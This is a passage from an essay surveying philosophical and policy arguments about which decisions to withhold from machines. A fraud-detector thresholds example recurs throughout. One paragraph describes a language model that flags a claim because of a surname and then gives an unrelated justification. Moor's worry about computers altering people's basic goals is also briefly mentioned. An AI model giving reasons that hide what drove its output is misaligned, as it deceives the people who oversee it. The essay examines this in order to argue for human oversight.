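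Her argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve as moral agents, however well or badly they have behaved. In grave decisions about a person's life, showing this respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision. A machine can't bear it, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability, and an official who merely reports the machine's output doesn't bear it either. A court that leaves sentencing to a machine therefore fails to respect the defendant, even if every human expert would have chosen the same sentence.

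Machines may one day be able to bear moral weight, but Susienka argues that even then they would lack the obligations people have to one another. However, a judge acquires her duties to defendants with her office, and a state could presumably give the same office to a sufficiently capable machine. This argument works only if some of these duties come from being a fellow human or citizen, which is plausible but needs its own defence.

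A more immediate objection is that many officials don't bear any of the weight of their decisions. Huq observes that facing a human decision-maker in a crowded welfare office or criminal court can itself be an indignity. A powerful stranger examines the person's failings, perhaps in public and in a hurry, and may dislike her. A machine's impersonal treatment might protect her dignity better.

Susienka could answer that an indifferent judge has failed in a duty, so the defendant has a legitimate complaint, whereas nobody can complain that a machine was callous. This reply preserves the principle, but it means that people deserve a *conscientious* human decision. A state without enough conscientious judges would then fail defendants whether it used indifferent judges or machines. Susienka seems to accept this, since she allows that handing decisions to machines may sometimes be the best option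 in an imperfect world, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge.

If the law fixes the penalty for an offence, the judge has no discretion, and it isn't obvious what her involvement adds. Susienka draws on the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who argues that every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. An official who had to return an escaped slave under the Fugitive Slave Act could have refused, and juries have sometimes acquitted defendants because they thought a law unjust. So a person applying a rule can object to it even when it gives them no discretion. That is valuable where a law might be monstrous, but it is hard to see its value for a parking fine. Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions and leaves the public to settle which ones count.

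She also objects that machines judge people by statistics about others like them, and claims that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. That claim is too strong, because doctors rely on such statistics for every prognosis. Huq discusses a more careful version of the point, using an example based on work by the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, in another room, concludes that the screen is probably blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief, but only the friend would have noticed if the screen had been another colour.

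The difference between evidence about a person and statistics about a group matters when an official wants to establish what somebody did. It would be wrong to convict a man of theft because 90% of the people in the room were thieves. The difference matters less for predictions, such as those in bail hearings, where everyone has to rely on patterns. It also doesn't separate people from machines very well, since a machine can examine camera footage and a human judge can rely on stereotypes.

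Susienka adds that handing over such decisions degrades the people who do it. She follows John Dewey, who thought that democracy depends on citizens feeling effectively responsible for their society, and fears that people who leave hard judgments to machines will lose both that feeling and the ability to make those judgments. She offers little evidence for this psychological prediction beyond the analogy with Dewey's account of citizens who feel shut out of politics. If it is right, it is a stronger reason against handing over many decisions at once than against handing over any one of them.

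### Judges who could be judged

Another reason to keep a decision is legitimacy, or whether the decider has any right to rule. Danaher made an early version of this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can understand the procedure and take part in it, however good the results. If governments come to depend on systems people can't follow, citizens lose that ability even as the results improve.

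One obvious objection is that existing government is hard to follow too. Huq suggests that an ordinary defendant may find criminal procedure about as baffling as an algorithm. Officials also make many decisions without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. Danaher could reply that a lawyer can explain criminal procedure to the defendant, whereas even the designers of some systems can't explain why the machine reached its result. But that reply would apply only to opaque machines, and it would weaken as engineers learned to explain them.

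Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the defendant. This role-reversibility makes judgment a form of self-rule, since the community is applying a law that binds all its members. A machine can't go to prison, so it can't judge on these terms however wise it is, and they conclude that the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

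Role-reversibility does seem to capture something about juries, but it fits other judges less well because it comes in degrees. A citizen who rules on asylum claims is very unlikely ever to need asylum, and a juvenile court judge can no longer be tried as a juvenile. Few people conclude that these judges have no right to decide, so role-reversibility can't be necessary for legitimacy, though it might still count in favour of a judge.

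Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility matters because it serves further, substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve some other way. For example, its purpose may be to discourage cruelty. Human judges may need to imagine themselves as the defendant because they are otherwise tempted to be harsh, but a machine without that temptation might not need this safeguard.

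In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle. A machine could give lighter sentences in suitable cases. Whether this would be mercy depends on whether mercy is only the lighter sentence or also requires someone who could have punished the offender, saw herself in him and held back.

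Huq considers mercy a poor foundation for a right to a human decision, because mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. This is a good objection to a defendant who claims she is owed mercy, but a weaker one to Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who are discussing what a legal system should make possible. A defendant who isn't entitled to mercy can still fairly object to a system that rules it out.

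### Is there a right to a human decision?

If any of these arguments succeed, people may have a moral right to a human decision. Governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed such a right in some form, according to *The right to human decision*. The philosopher John Tasioulas supports the idea, partly because he thinks the process behind a decision can matter as well as its result. Susienka also argues for such a right in some high-stakes cases and cites Huq as another advocate, but Huq examines the usual justifications and finds that none supports a general right.

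He first asks what the right would require. People choose a machine's training data, its purpose and the features it considers, so every machine decision already contains much human judgment. To mean anything, the right must require human judgment after the machine has classified the person concerned. Despite his broad title, he considers only high-volume decisions by the state for which plenty of past data exist, such as bail, welfare and some aspects of sentencing, and sets aside many of the questions that courts settle at trial.

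The most sympathetic case he discusses is Catherine Taylor's. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to support giving everyone in her position the right to appeal to a person.

Huq resists this conclusion in three ways. First, people with weak cases also appeal. People with money, education and confidence appeal more, and a human reviewer may wrongly side with them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades their children deserved. If they persuade the reviewers, the appeals make the grades less accurate overall.

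He also argues that human review often adds nothing. When the law lists exactly which facts count, raising other facts doesn't help an applicant. If the machine leaves out something important, officials should correct it for everybody, and individual appeals may delay that correction by making a bad system tolerable.

These are strong arguments against letting officials second-guess forecasts, but they are less convincing in Taylor's case. Her problem was a false record, and a law with a closed list of relevant facts still requires those facts to be true. The studies of probation officers show that people are poor at improving predictions of crime, which doesn't mean they are poor at checking whether a record belongs to the right woman. Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults in a system. A limited right to have a person check the facts would therefore survive most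 of his criticisms.

He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Courts could enforce it, and it would include protections for due process, privacy and equality. Someone in Taylor's position could demand that the state test and repair its system. He suspects that any remaining demand for a human decision-maker may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" and that the next generation may not share it. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his article as the most systematic analysis so far of the supposed right to a human decision.

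### What counts as better

A right to a better decision is useful only if somebody knows which decisions are better. *Hardwiring Hercules?* (Cox, 2026) uses this point to criticise both sides of the debate. Hercules is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, and "hardwiring" him means building a machine to pursue an objective its designers fixed in advance.

She is interested in normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do. A self-driving car might calculate almost exactly how much damage it would cause by swerving into one person or by staying on course and hitting five. Its designers could know this and still not know whether it should swerve. More data wouldn't help them decide, and neither would a car that obeyed their instructions perfectly.

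Cox first considers the argument that human judges can explain their decisions, which she regards as one of the best arguments for keeping them. People who demand an explanation want a justification that matches the reasons that actually produced the decision. Modern machine-learning systems often can't give one, but Cox argues that a good human judge often won't either.

Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that the law permits a deportation and 40% likely that the deportation would be a grave injustice. She might sensibly rule against it, because wrongly allowing it would be much worse than wrongly blocking it. Her written opinion will probably set out the legal arguments against deportation without mentioning that she thought they were more likely wrong than right. Her explanation then doesn't match her reasons, even though she has no bias to hide. So if an explanation is good enough only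 when it matches the real reasons for a decision, the need for explanations is not a reason to prefer her to a machine.

Cox then argues that the same uncertainty undermines the case for letting machines decide because they decide better. Designers who don't know which objective is right may pick one and build it in. For example, the designers of a sentencing tool might be torn between two theories of punishment and choose the slightly more plausible one. The tool will then impose the sentence that theory favors, even if the theory favors it only slightly and the sentence is outrageous under the other theory. If two sentences are equally good under the chosen theory, the tool may pick the one that is much worse under the other, which a thoughtful judge with the same doubts would avoid.

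This applies most clearly to machines with a single fixed objective. Cox acknowledges that engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about what people want, and thinks machines may be able to help with normative judgments. She thinks the debate should move from whether people or machines should decide to what she calls the scope of choice, which is whether to settle a moral doubt once, with a rule for thousands of cases, or to face it again in each case or on each issue.

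The scope of a vote can change the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man broke a contract. The first thinks the contract was valid and he broke it. The second thinks it was valid but he kept to it. The third thinks he did what the contract forbade, but that it was never valid. If they vote on the whole case, the man wins two to one. But he loses if they vote on each issue separately, because one majority finds that the contract was valid and another finds that he breached it.

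Cox doesn't claim to know the right scope in general. A car has no time to deliberate before a crash, so its makers must set a policy in advance, but courts may exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. Huq sees an advantage in deciding beforehand, because judgments built into a machine protect people from an official's whims. Both points are sound, and which matters more depends on how confident people are in the rule. A machine that applies a rule consistently is an improvement if people are confident in the rule, but if they aren't, it may repeat the same injustice thousands of times.

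### Living one's own life

The arguments about responsibility, respect and legitimacy mostly concern decisions about other people. In *Computers in control* (1999), Kuflik considers choices people make in their own lives, such as selecting a gift for a friend or solving the daily crossword. He argues that it would be inappropriate to leave these to a computer even if the computer were more reliable.

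He argues that a good life consists partly of doing things, not only of having them turn out well. Living with meaning and purpose requires people to use their own faculties and respond to others. If someone else does a person's crossword, the grid gets filled in, but the person misses out on solving it, which is the only part worth having. A gift is slightly different because the friend still gets something useful. But a gift also shows that the giver has thought about what the friend would like, and even a well-chosen present from a machine doesn't show this.

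Kuflik says that some tasks are unsuitable for anyone or anything other than oneself, so a busy executive who has his secretary buy his wife's birthday present makes the same mistake as one who has software do it. No improvement in machines could therefore affect the argument.

Its main weakness is that people differ about which activities matter to them. Some people hate choosing presents and would rather spend the afternoon with the friend. For them, handing over the choice might leave more time for the kind of life Kuflik recommends. He can accept this, since he claims only that there is some limit to how much of our lives others can live for us, not that the limit is the same for everyone. People can also keep part of a choice, as the reporter did by looking through Muse's suggestions.

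The argument also doesn't justify people keeping decisions that affect others. A surgeon may find that operating gives her life meaning, but that doesn't give her patients a reason to accept a higher risk of death if a machine would save more of them.

Kuflik sets one limit that also applies to expert matters. A person may reasonably defer to a more reliable expert, human or artificial, but can't reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. She must be ready to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is working as authorised, and to withdraw the authority if it isn't. This goes further than the decide-to-delegate rule because it requires people to check whether they should take a decision back. Kuflik also warns that people will magnify their own errors if they rely on programmed computers so heavily that they lose touch with the experience behind the programming.

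### Which decisions the reasons cover

For Flint's pipes, these reasons carry little weight against the argument that a machine gets better outcomes. Nobody's dignity depends on having a person predict where the bad pipes are, and the city can be held accountable for the tool it uses. People might still want to decide whose street is fixed first when money is short, because that is a question of fairness rather than prediction.

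Medical decisions divide in a similar way. If software reads scans better than doctors do, the case for letting it read them is strong, and a hospital can take responsibility for its mistakes. Susienka's argument applies later, when somebody has to tell a patient that there will be no more treatment. A doctor can rely on the machine's reading and still bear the weight of that decision, provided she understands and endorses it. Of the six steps, respect matters mainly at authorising, and most of the fact-gathering remains open to machines.

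More of these reasons apply to criminal punishment than to any other decision. Someone must answer for a wrongful sentence, the defendant deserves recognition, and citizens have an interest in judging one another under laws they share. Responsibility is an especially serious problem when machines choose targets in war, and critics of the practice also appeal to dignity. Role-reversibility applies less well there, since soldiers don't claim to govern the people they shoot. The case for keeping ordinary lending and benefits decisions is less clear. They can do great harm, but many apply fixed rules, and a right to have a person check the facts may cover most of what applicants could reasonably want.

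The reasons also differ in who can set them aside. Anyone may let a machine choose all the presents they give, and nobody else has much standing to object. A defendant who fears a prejudiced judge can perhaps waive her claim to human recognition, as Susienka allows. But if human judgment is part of how a community governs itself, it belongs to everyone, and one defendant's preference for a machine isn't enough to set it aside.

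## Rules proposed for which decisions to keep

The reasons for keeping decisions don't settle which ones to keep, so several writers have proposed rules for choosing them. Some rules sort decisions by how well the machine performs, and others by what the decision is about or how much damage it can do. The public could also do the sorting. An invented case makes the rules easier to compare.

### A fraud detector with two settings

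Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of the claims are fraudulent. The government department that pays the benefit has software that scores every claim for signs of fraud and flags those above a threshold. The threshold can be loose or strict.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 180 | 20 | 490 |
| Strict | 140 | 60 | 98 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one catches 40 more frauds and flags 392 more honest people, or 9.8 for each extra fraud. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. Many people would accept the loose threshold if the department only asked for another payslip, but if it stops payments for three months while it investigates, some honest claimants won't be able to pay their rent.

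If the average fraud costs the department $4,900, the loose threshold is worthwhile only if flagging an honest person does less than $500 worth of harm. Data about the claims can't show how bad it is to suspect an honest person of fraud, so somebody has to decide. The proposed rules differ on who that should be.

### How well the machine performs

Moor thought that people could find out how well computers make a given kind of decision only by testing them, and that logic couldn't settle the matter in advance. No computer can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop running, but people can't do this either.

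He proposed judging competence by the decider's track record and justifications. The track record matters most under clear standards, where people can classify every decision as correct or incorrect. If a gambler keeps backing winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to classify, so the justifications matter more. For example, a colleague can check a professor's reasons for each grade even though nobody can count how many of her grades are correct.

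Moor's example of a program that people could assess in this second way was MYCIN, which recommended drugs for bacterial infections. It applied more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion, and a doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a recommendation. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, and they might have disagreed among themselves about some of the rest.

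The software's record on fraud is informative only once somebody has decided how to weigh missed frauds against honest claims wrongly flagged, even though fraud looks like a matter of clear standards because each claim either is fraudulent or isn't. The strict threshold makes 158 mistakes and the loose one makes 510, while a program that flagged nobody would make 200. Counting all mistakes equally therefore makes the loose threshold look worse than having no detector, even though it catches nine tenths of the frauds. A real department would also know less than the table shows, since it learns about missed frauds only if it investigates some of the claims that the software passed.

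So the standards are clear for each claim but fuzzy for the threshold. Moor's test would require a justification for the threshold, but it doesn't rule out a machine supplying one.

Some researchers who study how people supervise machines propose a stricter rule, under which people would keep high-stakes decisions, and any parts of them that a machine could take over, unless the machine is significantly better at them. They worry mainly about fairly good machines, because a supervisor learns to trust a machine that is usually right and then misses its errors. They think a plainly unreliable tool is less dangerous in this respect, and can sometimes help, because the person keeps checking it.

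This rule requires deciding which people to compare the machine with. Sunstein argues, in Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), that an algorithm may do better than most people but worse than some. A department with one brilliant investigator might do well to give her the hardest claims and replace her colleagues with the software.

The rule also requires a measure of "better". Suppose the department's caseworkers, without any software, catch 150 frauds and flag 300 honest people. The loose threshold would catch 30 more frauds than they do and flag 190 more honest people. The strict one would catch 10 fewer frauds and flag 202 fewer honest people. Neither beats the caseworkers on both counts, so whoever defines "better" also sets the ratio. That person could easily be a junior official who writes the software's specification and doesn't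 realise that it involves a moral question.

Moor considered and rejected a cruder version of this rule, that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. He thought it might be right to accept slightly worse decisions to spare people boring or dangerous work, such as a very long space flight. He also doubted that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars much more safely than people did, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, he saw a persuasive case for not letting people take over.

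Moor's example can be consistent with the decide-to-delegate rule, though the two seem to conflict. It counts against a power to overrule each decision, but not against a power to end the whole arrangement. Passengers who can't overrule the car in traffic may still be able to vote to bring back steering wheels.

### Judges, psychiatrists and basic values

Weizenbaum wouldn't have accepted a good track record as a reason to give computers the work of judges or psychiatrists. In the passage Moor quotes, he granted that a computer might sometimes reach the right decision, but always on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns. He found it obscene even to ask what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer.

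Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A foreign doctor unfamiliar with a community's way of life may still treat its sick better than anyone there could, and a computer can be good at treating infections without ever having one. Moor was also unsure whether "bases" meant a computer's internal workings or the justifications it could offer. He thought Weizenbaum hadn't shown that either was always unacceptable. A computer might one day justify its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

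This is a good reply to the claim that computers must be incompetent, but Weizenbaum had already granted that their decisions might be correct. His objection is more plausible as a claim about who should decide, and so is a forerunner of Susienka's argument about moral weight.

The rule is attractive because people can easily tell who is a judge. But sorting decisions by profession works poorly. A judge also schedules hearings and adds up the days a prisoner has already served, and it is hard to see why a machine shouldn't do either. The rule also misses people who pass judgment without being judges. The benefits department employs no judges, so it could set the fraud threshold however it liked unless the rule extended to everyone who judges other people.

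Moor set one limit of his own, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values should be or what priority each should have. His examples of such goals were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge other decisions by whether they serve these goals, but by definition there are no further goals by which to judge the basic ones. A computer that could change people's basic goals might promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people. Moor thought this limit would still leave computers a great deal to decide, since people seldom change their basic values.

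The part about priorities makes the limit larger than he suggests. A fraud threshold sets a priority between protecting public money and leaving honest people alone. If that priority is basic, people have to set it, and presumably also the threshold of every cancer test and smoke alarm, since each trades missed cases against false alarms. If it isn't basic, a computer may set it, and could then give almost no weight to the distress of honest claimants without any change to the department's official values.

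Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, disputes the limit on computers choosing values and goals. She suggests that it isn't possible to stop them from doing so, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making.

With the fraud detector, this can happen if nobody in the department thinks about the ratio and an engineer trains the software to make as few mistakes as possible. That treats a missed fraud and a wrongly flagged person as equally bad, which favours the strict threshold. Weighting them equally is a controversial view about what matters, but nobody chose it. If the engineer instead trains the software to imitate past caseworkers, it will pick up roughly the ratio they happened to use, along with any habit they had of suspecting some groups more than others.

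This is a serious problem for using Moor's limit to separate decisions that involve values from those that don't, because very few decisions would involve none. The limit works better as a duty on people to look for the priorities inside a system and set them deliberately. The department could decide, say, that missing one fraud is as bad as flagging five honest people. It would then use the strict threshold, because the loose one flags 9.8 honest people for each extra fraud it catches. The software's decisions would then reflect values that people had chosen.

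How far this can go depends on the system. The detector has one threshold, which a committee could settle quickly. An AI agent that handled whole claims would make many smaller choices, such as how often to remind someone about a missing form before closing the case. Nobody could set a priority for each of these in advance, so Johnson's objection is much stronger for such agents.

### Descriptions and verdicts

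Another way to sort decisions is by the kind of output a machine produces. In *Meaningful human control over opaque machines*, Robbins (2020) imagines software that classifies a photograph. The labels "man", "black bag" and "inside" are descriptions. The label "bad" is a thin evaluation, a judgment of the man with almost no description of him. "Suspicious" and "dangerous" are thick evaluations, which combine judgment with description.

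Robbins would restrict machines to descriptions. The software could report that a man is "loitering" and "solitary", and a person would decide whether he is suspicious. People can check the description, and somebody is accountable for the verdict. This matters because labels like "suspicious" do harm. If residents of a white neighbourhood keep reporting a man to the police as "suspicious", perhaps only because he is black, he will probably have to deal with the police, and he will learn that he isn't welcome there.

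*Evaluative output* is a convenient name for a machine's verdict that something is good, bad, suspicious or deserving. Robbins returned to the subject in *What machines shouldn’t do* (2025), which gives four reasons against delegating such outputs:

- Nobody can establish how effective a machine is at evaluating.
- Machines lack the moral agency that evaluation requires.
- A machine that evaluates would be in a position to change people's values.
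- People judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, and contemporary AI can't provide them.

"Loitering" isn't a very good example of a description. To loiter is to hang around without a good reason, and in some places it is an offence. A machine that labels someone a loiterer therefore relies on a judgement about which reasons are good. A man who stands outside a bank for 20 minutes, for example, may be loitering, or he may be waiting for his wife.

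The machine could instead report that a man has stood within ten metres of the door for 20 minutes. This is much closer to a pure description, but somebody still chose to have the machine report this rather than that he is holding flowers. A guard told only the first fact will probably reach a different verdict from one told both. Choosing what to describe therefore always involves evaluation, even when the description itself involves very little. Robbins's remark that people can verify descriptions may be a better guide than the distinction between facts and values. Two guards who disagree about what makes someone suspicious can still use a watch and a tape measure to agree on how long the man stood there and how far he was from the door.

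People can also measure how well a machine reaches some verdicts. "Fraudulent" is an accusation, but the department can compare the software's flags with what its investigators later find. Robbins could reply that the investigators do the evaluating and the software only predicts their findings, which seems right for fraud. But if predicting a human verdict counts as description, the rule would forbid very little. It could also allow "suspicious", provided the word meant only that a trained guard would find this man suspicious.

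Applied strictly, the rule would change what the fraud software shows its users. It could report that a claimant declared no income and that an employer's records show $900 a month. It couldn't call the claim "high risk", because that means the risk is high enough to act on. Each caseworker would decide which discrepancies justified an investigation, and so would set her own ratio, probably without expressing it as a number. One caseworker might flag 15 honest people for each extra fraud, while her colleague might flag only two. The rule keeps the ratio with people, but it doesn't ensure that any of them knows what it is or has to defend it.

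### Whether a machine can give its reasons

Changes in technology could affect Robbins's fourth reason more than the others. It was never true of MYCIN, which used the same rules to reach its recommendations and to explain them. The reason is about opaque machine learning. Robbins (2022) made this explicit in *What Machine's Shouldn't Do*, arguing that many machines can't explain their outputs, so people shouldn't use them for decisions that require a justifying explanation.

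Language models make the claim harder to assess, because they will write a justification for almost any verdict. A person can check whether the justification is good by looking for undeclared income in the employer's records. It is much harder to tell whether the stated reasons led the model to flag the claim. A model might flag a claim because of the claimant's surname and then cite a real but trivial discrepancy. The department could test for this by changing only the surnames on a batch of claims. If the flags change and the stated reasons never mention surnames, those reasons are incomplete at best.

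For a single claimant, a good reason that somebody has checked may be enough, because whether she declared her income doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the reason. It isn't enough for the next 10,000 claims, because a department that doesn't know what makes the model flag a claim can't predict when the flags will be wrong. To say that AI can't provide reasons that justify a decision therefore seems too strong, but a fluent justification alone isn't evidence of how the model will treat the next case.

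Human decisions can be opaque too. Cox's judge, for example, leaves her real doubts out of her written opinion. The British Psychological Society reports an argument by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that human decision-makers "are often just as much of a black box" as the algorithms meant to replace them. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions better.

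If human reasons are often hidden too, opacity alone can't explain why verdicts should be left to people. A rule based on opacity also might not last, since engineers may find ways to make machines less opaque. Robbins's claim about moral agency doesn't have this weakness. But it relies on the same ideas about respect and responsibility that other writers use, and those ideas support keeping grave decisions more clearly than they support keeping every evaluation. For example, a machine that calls a restaurant "good" is evaluating it, but hardly anyone is wronged if the meal is disappointing.

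### The power to hurt, destroy or deceive

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI suggested five principles for an ethical code. Four were fairly general; one, for example, was that AI should serve the common good. The fifth, according to UK Parliament's *AI report published*, was that nobody should give AI "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The committee's principle is stricter than any test of competence because it has no exception for machines that do these things better, or less often, than people. Its scope depends heavily on what "power to hurt" means. For example, automated insulin pumps give doses that nobody individually approves, and a bad dose can kill the user. If any power to cause serious injury counts, the principle would forbid these pumps.

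Perhaps the committee meant only the power to hurt people on purpose. That reading allows the pump and still forbids a weapon that picks its own targets. But it works less well for deception, which is normally deliberate. It would forbid a computer to bluff at poker. It would also forbid a program that poses as a confused pensioner to keep telephone swindlers talking, though most people would welcome such a program. An acceptable version of the principle would have to specify whom a machine may deceive and for what purpose.

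On the narrow reading, the principle doesn't apply to the fraud detector, because the detector hurts honest claimants only by mistake. The broad reading forbids the detector from stopping anyone's payments by itself, whichever threshold the department uses. Neither reading restricts the ratio. The principle limits what software may do alone, so a department could comply by having a clerk approve every decision to stop payments, and still choose a threshold that flags hundreds of honest people for the clerk to review.

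### Coercion and irreversible harm

A more elaborate rule applies to governments. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, hold that a state can't legitimately delegate certain decisions to algorithms, however capable the algorithms become. They call these decisions the "Non-Delegable Core", a term from an earlier paper by Engin and Hand. A decision belongs to the core if any of the following is true:

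- It determines somebody's fundamental rights.
- It exercises coercive power.
- Its consequences are irreversible.
- It requires a moral judgment about the circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

For such decisions, a human must be "constitutively present in the act of deciding". Supervising from a distance or reviewing the results afterwards isn't enough.

Engin and colleagues distinguish their rule from Weizenbaum's, which they say came from his belief that computers lack compassion and wisdom. Their own argument is about accountability, and they take no position on whether algorithms decide worse than people. They separate accountability from answerability. Officials can make a machine answerable by logging its outputs and auditing its performance, but only a person or an institution can bear responsibility, which involves being subject to sanction or removal.

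Engin and colleagues reply to three objections. The first is that a machine's decisions are already human decisions, because people designed the rules it follows. They answer that the decisions in the core are those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. The second is that another AI could oversee the machine. They reply that this lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They accept that these gains are real, but answer that such gains improve what the system does without providing anyone to answer for it.

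The answer about rules applies to only some decisions in the core. A fixed fine for filing a tax return late is coercive, and coercion alone is enough to put a decision in the core. But a legislature can specify the fine completely in advance, and its members can lose their seats over it. Engin and colleagues haven't shown why the people who made such a rule couldn't answer for its results.

They also describe a paradox in which officials become less able to second-guess a machine as it improves, so the pressure to defer to it grows. Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices. The government progressively removed human review of the notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts later turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt is good evidence that removing reviewers is dangerous and can make it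 hard to tell who is responsible, but it is weaker evidence for a rule that holds however capable the machine is, because this machine was producing unlawful debts.

The benefits department is a hard case for this rule because Engin and colleagues give a single welfare determination as a typical core decision. Taken literally, the rule would require a person to take part in all 10,000 decisions, including the approval of 9,800 honest claims, even though no claimant needs protection from a prompt and correct payment. Engin and colleagues themselves hold that a state fails the public by declining to use a system that would materially improve results for them.

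Letting the software approve claims and requiring a person for every refusal would be more sensible. The staff's workload would then depend on the threshold. If each flagged claim took 15 minutes, staff would need about 60 hours under the strict threshold and about 168 under the loose one. If the department kept the loose threshold and hired nobody, staff would have about five minutes for each flagged claim, though a person would still take part in the decision, at least formally.

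Even a conscientious caseworker with plenty of time wouldn't be setting the ratio of honest people flagged to extra frauds caught, because she decides about one claimant at a time and nothing in the file shows that ratio. For effects that appear only across many decisions, Engin and colleagues have a separate provision that requires an institution to monitor the whole pattern continuously, with the power to correct it. Their main examples are content moderation and ranking, which can gradually narrow what the public sees, but they also mention welfare assessments that disadvantage some groups over many decisions.

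If this provision applies to the fraud detector, the monitoring institution is responsible for watching the ratio. That is better than leaving it to a caseworker or an engineer's default setting, because the institution could see the numbers and would have to defend them. But the provision doesn't specify what the ratio should be.

### Asking people what they want to keep

AI4People proposes that the public, industry and governments jointly assess which decisions people should keep. This is a procedure rather than a criterion, so its results would depend on what the participants think.

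Between April and July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026). They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, ranging from searching for recipes to supporting someone in emotional distress. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 answers. The main question was how much of the task respondents would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

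Respondents wanted AI to do the entire task in 15% of the answers, none of it in 16%, and part of it in the rest. The average answer differed by area, as this selection shows. The scale runs from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
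| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

None of the nine areas had a majority who wanted to keep the whole task, so it would be difficult to turn answers like these into a list of reserved decisions. Even for mental health, about two thirds of the answers left some part of the task to AI. People also disagreed about personal finance, where almost as many wanted to hand over everything as wanted to hand over nothing.

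Wheeler and colleagues also found that trust in the AI was by far the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more delegation. People also delegated more if they had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They delegated slightly less if they feared that their lives would become less exciting or fulfilling, which fits Kuflik's argument about living one's own life.

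A task's effect on the well-being of people the respondents cared about made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because most of the moral arguments treat effects on others as central. The statistical method may partly explain the result. Wheeler and colleagues compared tasks at the same level of trust, which would hide some of the effect if people trust AI less when others could get hurt.

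When respondents described in their own words how AI should do a task, they asked for help or advice in 66% of the usable answers and asked it to carry out the task itself in 48%. Some asked for both. One person wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues take such answers as a sign that people favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. But respondents explicitly asked for review, approval or a final decision in only 8.8% of the answers. Many of those who asked for help may have assumed they would still be in charge. If so, designers shouldn't leave out the approval step just because people didn't ask for it.

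The sample wasn't typical of the public either. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and an online survey platform, and 62% of respondents had a positive view of AI. In a Pew survey that Wheeler and colleagues cite, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

People's survey answers may also differ from their choices. AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes research by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen which found that general objections to algorithms fell away in concrete situations, where people mostly considered what they stood to gain. The objections may never have been very serious, but people also give up things they value when a convenient offer is in front of them, and they may want a rule because they know this. Choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

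This kind of survey question doesn't suit decisions about other people. Wheeler and colleagues asked what respondents would hand over on their own behalf, and a benefits department doesn't act on behalf of the people it suspects. Anyone running a public assessment of the fraud detector would have to ask participants how many honest people the department may flag to catch one more fraud, and explain what happens to those people. The result would also depend heavily on who took part. Most taxpayers will never claim the benefit, so the honest people flagged will nearly always be somebody else. If these taxpayers outvote the claimants, they may well accept 9.8 or even 20 honest people flagged for each extra fraud caught.

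## What meaningful human control requires

Suppose a benefits department has decided how many honest claimants it is willing to flag to catch one more fraud. That decision achieves little if the software doesn't follow it, or if nobody understands the software well enough to tell whether it does. Theories of meaningful human control try to specify what must be true of a machine, and of the people around it, to prevent both failures.

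### From weapons to cars and welfare offices

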